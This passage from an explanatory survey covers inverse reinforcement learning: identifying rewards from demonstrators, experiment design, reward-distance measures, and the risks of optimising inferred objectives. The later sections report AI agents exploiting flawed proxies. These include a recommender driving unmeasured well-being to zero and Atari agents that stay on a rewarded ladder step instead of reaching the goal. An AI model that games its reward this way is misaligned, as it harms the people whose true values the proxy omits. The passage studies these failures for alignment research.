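In another experiment, a small language model was trained to judge solutions to arithmetic problems that required up to five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool and made dummy calls to the others. The learned scores ranked a correct solution above a nearly correct one 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32.3%, below the 50% that a constant score would achieve.

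Kim and colleagues prove that the method can recover the right set of rewards even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. Together, the demonstrators' behaviour must rule out every wrong reward, and the bounds must be correct and fairly tight. In the driving example, a learner who wrongly assumed both drivers were perfect would have to set *a* and *b* to zero. Bounds that are too loose fail to exclude some wrong rewards. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance. The bounds are normative assumptions of the kind Mindermann and Armstrong had in mind, since anyone who knows how much a demonstrator loses already knows something about the reward. They are modest assumptions, though, because a driving instructor can often say roughly how good a pupil is without being able to define good driving.

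### Agents that are still learning

Some agents choose badly at first because they are still learning what they like. A new subscriber to a film service may try several genres before discovering that she enjoys thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer while such an agent is still learning. The observer sees which films the subscriber chooses but not how much she enjoys each one.

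Suppose the observer assumes only that her average loss per choice, compared with always picking her favourite, shrinks towards zero. The observer can do nearly as well as she does by predicting that whatever she chose last is her favourite. Its total loss is at most hers plus 1, because it repeats her choices one step late. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee accurate estimates of her rewards. Once she has settled on thrillers, the observer may be unable to tell from her choices whether she finds comedies almost as good or unbearable.

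The observer can recover more if the subscriber chooses by a softmax rule with a known noise level, using estimates that converge to her true enjoyment. The frequencies of her choices then reveal the rewards, once the observer fixes their sum. So softmax choices reveal more than strictly optimal ones even when the agent starts out not knowing her own rewards. Both results apply to long records, but early on, an observer who mistakes exploration for preference will recommend whatever the subscriber happened to try.

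### Inferring beliefs as well as preferences

An agent that plans perfectly can still make bad choices if its beliefs are false. A learner could try to infer the agent's beliefs and preferences together, but Rawat and Rust show that, in general, the unknowns outnumber the observations. The commuter's behaviour, for example, consists of two numbers, the chance of staying at home and the chance of staying at the office. From these, the learner would have to infer four rewards, four beliefs about where each action leads, and a discount factor.

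Economists usually solve this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities, so the learner can estimate the beliefs from what actually happens. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and point out that inverse reinforcement learning methods that never model the environment implicitly make it too.

The learner can instead fix the preferences and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis in which the researchers could reasonably assume that servers want only to win the game. This assumption fixed the reward, and with some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer how players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. They attributed the players' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs.

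*Math for AI safety* (2026) explains how this works with a simpler case. An agent wants to cure a patient and can choose between two treatments. A hidden variable determines which one works. An experimenter varies the probability *α* that the first treatment is the right one and finds the value at which the agent switches treatments. Suppose the agent thinks that the first treatment cures a patient with probability *c*₁ when it is the right one, and the second with probability *c*₂ when it is the right one. The agent switches when *αc*₁ = (1 − *α*)*c*₂, so if it switches at *α* = 0.25, it must believe that *c*₁ is three times *c*₂. The inference fails if the agent also cares about something else, such as the cost of the treatments.

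Rawat and Rust note that there has been little work on distinguishing an inability to optimise from irrational beliefs. One recent attempt, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, fits language models' preferences and decision errors at the same time. The joint fit generally predicted new choices better than assuming that the models act optimally on the preferences they were meant to have. It also did better than fitting only the errors or only the preferences. This is good evidence that the models' preferences differ from the intended ones and that their choices aren't optimal. But the planner theorem still applies, because a model with the opposite preferences that chose against them in the same pattern would make the same choices. The researchers can reject this alternative only because the form they chose for the errors doesn't allow a model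 to favour its worst option.

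## Gathering better observations and checking the result

Changing an agent's situation can shrink the set of objectives compatible with its choices, whereas watching it for longer in the same situation only reduces noise. The baker's second kitchen shrank the set, and so does removing items from a menu when shoppers overlook some of them. Several results show which changes are enough for agents that act over time.

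### Changing the environment or the discount factor

The commuter's behaviour fits a reward for every possible value of being at the office. Cao and colleagues prove that a second policy removes this freedom if it comes from the same reward in a sufficiently different situation. To state the condition, let *w* and *w̃* be any two functions of the state, and look for solutions to

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state and action,

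where the tildes mark the second situation. Adding the left side to the reward leaves behaviour unchanged in the first situation, and adding the right side leaves it unchanged in the second. If the two sides match only when *w* or *w̃* is constant, then adding a constant is the only change to the reward that neither situation reveals. The two policies therefore identify the reward up to a constant.

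In the commuter example, an employer could lower the discount factor by announcing that the job may end after any step, since people give less weight to rewards they may not be there to collect. The table shows how often the commuter would set out from home under each of the three rewards that fit the original behaviour.

| Situation | *v*(office) = 0 | *v*(office) = 10 | *v*(office) = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
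| Original, with a discount factor of 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Discount factor of 0.5 | 50% | 1% | 99% |
| Discount factor of 0.89 | 50% | 47% | 53% |
| Roadworks that stop half of the trips | 50% | 7% | 94% |
| Last step before a known end | 50% | under 1% | over 99% |

The method in the last row needs only one agent. Nothing follows the final step, so the choice there depends only on the immediate reward. Cao and colleagues prove that watching one agent approach a known deadline can identify the reward up to a constant. The reward must stay the same over time, the learner must know what each final state is worth, and the agent must have varied enough moves. A commuter who starts at home two steps before the deadline meets the last condition.

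*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows how to check the condition for two situations by calculation. Both policies must imply the same reward, which gives one equation for each state and action. With *n* states there are 2*n* unknown state values, *n* for each situation. The paper proves that the policies identify the reward up to a constant exactly when 2*n* − 1 of the equations are independent. The commuter example needs three independent equations out of four, and either the roadworks or a new discount factor provides them. If only the discount factor changes, the agent's actions must lead to sufficiently different places.

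All of this assumes softmax agents with a known noise level, and a learner who knows the transitions and discount factors exactly. If the transitions are estimated, small errors can make dependent equations look independent. Even a correct count of independent equations can mislead, because they may be only barely independent. A discount factor of 0.89 identifies the commuter's reward as well as one of 0.5 does in theory, but the learner would have to tell 50% from 47%, which takes about a thousand observations. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend checking how strongly the solution magnifies errors, as measured by the ratio of the largest to the second-smallest singular value of the equations.

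The roadworks also help only if the commuter's reward depends on setting out, not on arriving. Otherwise *S′*-redistribution can give a failed trip any reward, so each column of the table can fit whatever the commuter does. A new discount factor creates no new events, so it avoids the problem. (This argument is an original derivation.)

Some rewards cannot be identified no matter how many experts the learner watches. Suppose the commuter enjoys sunny days. Nothing they do affects the weather, so adding a reward for every sunny day doesn't change their choices in any environment. The paper proves that this happens whenever part of the state evolves independently of the actions and of everything else. Missing this reward doesn't hurt predictions of the commuter's choices, but it would matter to someone deciding whether to move them to a sunnier city.

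Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features reduces the variety needed. If no combination of the features gives every step the same reward, enough variety can identify even the constant. The paper also shows that even when two experts' behaviour does not identify the reward, a learner can sometimes use it to find the best policy for a third environment.

### Choosing the experiments

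Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner design the environments. They assume that the agents always choose optimally and that the reward depends only on the state. They treat rescaling the reward or adding a constant to it as a choice of units, and they exclude the constant reward. Further experiments can then remove the remaining ambiguity.

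If the learner can set the transitions freely, the procedure has two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay in its current state or move to the partner. Its choice shows which of the two is better. One experiment can compare every pair at once, so repeated rounds quickly find the best state, and a similar knockout finds the worst.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying and a gamble on ending up in the best or the worst state forever. Adjust the odds after each answer to close in on the point where the agent is indifferent.

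The second stage applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's method to all states at once. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of *d*/*ε*, where *d* is the number of states and *ε* is the error the learner accepts. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 experiments are enough.

Few experimenters can move an agent from any state to any other, so Amin and Singh also consider a learner who must choose from a fixed list of environments. They suggest repeatedly picking the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of rewards still compatible with the observed behavior. This strategy needs at most a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible one.

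They tested the idea on a simulated agent in a 10-by-10 grid where the learner could only build walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the best of the many methods they tried was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. After 25 mazes, the largest error was 0.27 with chosen mazes and 0.97 with the better of two random methods, a level the chosen mazes had reached after 16.

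### When the learner does not know how far ahead agents plan

Discount factors are hard to observe. Doctors in an intensive care unit may agree on what is good for patients but differ in how soon they take them off a ventilator, because some give more weight to the next few hours. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors.

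For softmax experts, they show that if the assumed discount factors are wrong, either no reward fits all the policies or exactly one does, up to a constant, and that one may be wrong. The second result is worse because a perfect and unique fit looks like success. In their experiments with more than two experts, only a small range of discount factors allowed any fit. This makes sense because each extra expert adds a whole policy to explain but only one new unknown. The method still relies on the experts sharing a reward, and doctors don't share one if they disagree about how much discomfort a patient should bear.

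### Agents that respond to the learner

Sometimes the learner is part of the agent's environment. Suppose rangers patrol the north and the south of a park equally often. One poacher gains 4 in an area without rangers and nothing in an area with them, while another gains 2 in either area, regardless of where the rangers are. Both expect 2 from either area, so each splits their time evenly, and the rangers can't tell them apart however long they watch under this patrol. If the rangers always patrol the north, and the poachers choose by softmax with a noise level of 1, the first goes south 98% of the time while the second still splits their time evenly.

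Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove that a learner who observes only one fixed pair of strategies can end up with a poor strategy, even after infinitely many observations. They propose that the learner vary its own strategy and observe how the follower responds. After a warm-up phase, the learner estimates the follower's reward each round, then picks the strategy it expects will reduce its remaining uncertainty most once it sees the follower's response. The aim is to find a good strategy for the learner, which may not require recovering the follower's full reward.

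After *K* rounds, the loss from acting on the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K*, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the loss takes about four times as many rounds. No method can improve on this rate in the hardest games. In a simulated anti-poaching game, the method roughly matched or beat every alternative, including some that were given observations from an equilibrium of the game.

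The learner must be able to commit to a strategy that the follower then responds to, and must know the relevant features and the follower's noise level. The guarantee covers only games in which each round is independent of the others. The warm-up can be very long because it grows exponentially with how strongly the follower responds to rewards. The method also assumes that every response is sincere, but a poacher who knew that the rangers were experimenting might avoid his favourite area for a few weeks to mislead them.

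### One objective or the whole set

Many objectives usually still fit after the learner has used all the observations. Whether this matters depends on the decision. The two kitchens showed that a tray of bread is worth between one and two trays of cakes to the baker, so 1 ≤ *c*₁/*c*₂ ≤ 2. Suppose an assistant must choose among three production plans for the baker. The table gives each plan's value in trays of cakes.

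| Plan (bread, cakes) | *c*₁/*c*₂ = 1 | *c*₁/*c*₂ = 4/3 | *c*₁/*c*₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,0) | 4 | 5.33 | 8 |
| (1,4) | 5 | 5.33 | 6 |
| (3,2) | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The plan (3,2) is best or tied for best at every ratio in the range. It beats (4,0) by 2 − *c*₁/*c*₂ and (1,4) by 2*c*₁/*c*₂ − 2, and neither difference is negative in that range. The assistant can therefore choose (3,2) without knowing the weights.

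If (3,2) is unavailable, the answer depends on the weights. The baker prefers (4,0) if a tray of bread is worth more than 4/3 trays of cakes, and (1,4) if it is worth less. An assistant that kept the whole range of weights would know that it needs to ask the baker only which of these is true, whereas one that had picked a single pair of weights would choose confidently and might be wrong.

If the assistant cannot ask, it needs some rule for choosing, and the obvious rules depend on arbitrary details. If every ratio *c*₁/*c*₂ from 1 to 2 is equally likely, bread is worth 1.5 trays of cakes on average, so (4,0) is worth 6 trays of cakes and (1,4) is worth 5.5. But the assistant could just as well treat every value of *c*₂/*c*₁ from 0.5 to 1 as equally likely. Cakes are then worth 0.75 trays of bread on average, and both plans are worth 4 trays of bread. Minimising the largest possible loss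 has the same problem. Measured in cakes, choosing (4,0) could lose up to 1 tray and choosing (1,4) could lose up to 2, but measured in bread, either choice could lose up to 1.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, find a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning. Methods that average over compatible rewards often treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, which makes some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any data. Lazzati and Metelli instead bound the state values and the advantages, which measure how much worse each action is than the best one. Every policy of the kind they consider then gets equal weight in the original environment, though possibly not in a new one.

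A policy's total reward is linear in the reward function, so the policy that is best for the average of the compatible rewards also does best on average across them. Lazzati and Metelli derive simple formulas for this average, which they call the centroid. For a strictly optimal expert, the centroid is 1 for the action the expert took in each visited state and 0 for the other actions in that state. For a softmax expert who can reach every state, it is log *π*(*a*|*s*), up to scale and a constant. Demonstrations alone are enough to estimate both centroids, and the best policy for the centroid is also best for the true reward as long as the environment stays the same.

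In a new environment, the centroid favours repeating the expert's actions in the places the expert visited. Lazzati and Metelli saw this in a grid world with the effect of the arrow keys reversed. Repeating the actions is reasonable if the expert valued the actions themselves, but it can fail if the expert used them to get somewhere. In the commuter example, the centroid is the reward with *v*(office) = 0, which predicts that the commuter sets out 50% of the time in every row of the earlier table. The other two rewards average out to it, so reporting only the centroid hides that the commuter might love or hate the journey. It seems better to report the set of rewards, or at least the decisions on which they disagree, and to use an average only when someone has to act.

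### Testing the fit

A record of purchases that satisfies GARP is evidence of maximising only if other behaviour would probably have failed the test. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring how likely such a failure is by simulating shoppers who pick a bundle at random on each budget line. The test's power is the share of these shoppers who violate GARP.

The first two purchases in the revealed-preference example give the test very little power. A random shopper would violate GARP only by choosing a Monday bundle from the one-twelfth of the budget line that was affordable on Tuesday and a Tuesday bundle from the 73% that was affordable on Monday. This happens about 6% of the time, so passing shows almost nothing. With any two straight budget lines for two goods, fewer than a quarter of random shoppers would violate GARP (another original derivation), so a serious test needs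 many budgets that cross each other. Economists can arrange this in a laboratory, but in household data a rise in income often makes everything from earlier years affordable, so the budgets rarely cross.

Even a powerful test only rejects shoppers who behave like the simulated ones. A shopper who always spends a third of the budget on the first good, out of pure habit, will never violate GARP.

Prediction is a stricter test if the learner holds back whole situations. If it holds back a random tenth of the commuter's steps, all three rewards will predict them equally well. Holding back the baker's second kitchen is more informative because the weights (5,1) fit the small kitchen perfectly but predict (3,0) in the large one, where the baker made (1,4). Successful predictions support the objective only for the kinds of change the learner tried. They also can't distinguish an agent that tries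 to maximize a reward from one that tries to minimize the opposite reward.

When the learner knows the true reward, as in a simulation, it can measure how far the inferred one is from it. Comparing the numbers directly would penalise harmless differences such as potential shaping. EPIC, which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes the effect of shaping from both rewards and then computes the correlation *ρ* between them over a chosen mix of steps. The distance is

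√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for a perfect correlation and 1 for a perfectly negative one. The result depends on the mix of steps. If the mix gives little weight to a rare step with a hugely inflated reward, the distance will be small, yet an agent that maximises the inferred reward may seek out exactly that step.

STARC distances, which Joar Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023, take the environment's transitions into account. A small distance guarantees that choosing a policy by the inferred reward cannot go badly wrong in that environment. Skalse and Abate's measure of how wrong an inferred reward can be, from the previous section, is one such distance. The guarantee does not extend to other environments. The commuter's three rewards predict completely different behaviour during the roadworks, yet the STARC distance between any two of them is 0 in the original environment. The EPIC distance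 there is also 0 if every possible step gets equal weight. The learner should therefore measure distances in the environment where it will use the reward.

Outside simulations, the true reward is usually unavailable. The learner can still compare rewards inferred from two halves of the data, but agreement between them shows only that the method is stable.

### Optimising an objective that leaves something out

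An objective can pass these tests and still do harm when a powerful system maximises it, because the system will search for outcomes unlike any in the record. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study objectives that omit something people value. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot maximises a stand-in objective, or proxy, that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

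The first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could reduce an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources for one the proxy includes.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but the last two are hard to measure, so the proxy contains only the first two. The squares of the four attributes sum to at most 100. The states in this table are made up, on the assumption that no attribute can fall below zero.

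| State (revenue, quality, diversity, well-being) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Start: (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| Midway: (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| End: (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while the true value rises and then falls below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in their simulation, whichever two attributes they put in the proxy. Someone who checked the system early would have concluded that it worked well.

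Their second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. If, for every level of true value, the feasible states at least that good form a bounded set, then maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, the condition is that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or makes it bad. Diminishing returns to every attribute, with some technical assumptions, are enough to meet this condition. If the condition fails, some incomplete proxy can be maximised without this guaranteed loss.

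The result matters because inferred objectives can easily omit attributes. An attribute may be missing from the learner's list of features, or it may have hardly varied in the record, like the oxygen that no robot could learn about from the state of Alice's house. Reporting every compatible objective doesn't help in that case, because they all omit the same attribute.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute at its current level, so that gains in a suitable proxy are real gains. But the robot then has to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed. The second is to update the proxy regularly, always including the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. At the start of the example, revenue and quality each add about seven times as much value per unit as diversity and well-being. Midway, all four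 add the same amount, so the person should stop the robot there.

This works if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the proxy. Without the first assumption, the only plan that is safe in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately. Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state. At each update, the proxy contains the attributes that add the most and the least, and the robot leaves the others alone. A learner that knows only the slope of *V* near the current outcome could follow this procedure, as long as it keeps observing as the outcome changes.

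### Rewarding the steps along the way

An inferred reward can also go wrong by including too much. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy consider rewards that give some credit to states people value only because of where they lead (*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, 2025). For example, someone who goes to the dentist for healthy teeth would not want a system that keeps them in the chair.

The model has three states. Ordinary life has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability *ε* and reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there, the agent can stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward *M* and then returns the agent to ordinary life. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

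Take *M* = 100 and *ε* = 0.01. Under the true reward, an agent that always moves on averages 0.97 per step, and one that stays in the intermediate state averages −1, the worst possible result. Suppose the inferred reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state +1, which is 1% of the reward for the goal. Staying there then earns 1 per step, while always moving on earns 0.99, because the agent spends almost all its time waiting in ordinary life. An agent that maximises the inferred reward therefore stays in the intermediate state forever.

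Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that, in this model, an inferred reward that mixes any fixed share of state value into the true reward leads to the worst possible behaviour once *M* is large enough and *ε* small enough. With the numbers above, a 3% share is sufficient. Potential shaping avoids the problem because staying in a state earns no further bonus.

Standard methods of learning from comparisons can produce this error because they show people pairs of short clips and assume that people judge only the reward inside each clip. If people also consider what is likely to happen next, the learned reward includes some of the state value. Marklund and colleagues prove that when the clips are single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the reward learned from unlimited data equals the state value plus a constant. This reward predicts every comparison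 perfectly, so more comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. In the three-state model, it leads to the worst behaviour even when *M* is only slightly above 1, if *ε* is small.

The theorems about harm cover only the three-state model, and real inferred rewards are unlikely to be such exact mixtures. But Marklund and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2018 study in which agents learned to play Atari games using rewards inferred from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder to get a key. It received learned reward for reaching the top of the ladder, and it stayed there. In *Private Eye*, the agent walked back and forth under a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch him.

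In both games, the agent could repeat the rewarded step any number of times but could not keep returning to the goal. Before anyone relies on a reward, a learner can check for this combination by training an agent on that reward in a simulator and watching where the agent ends up.
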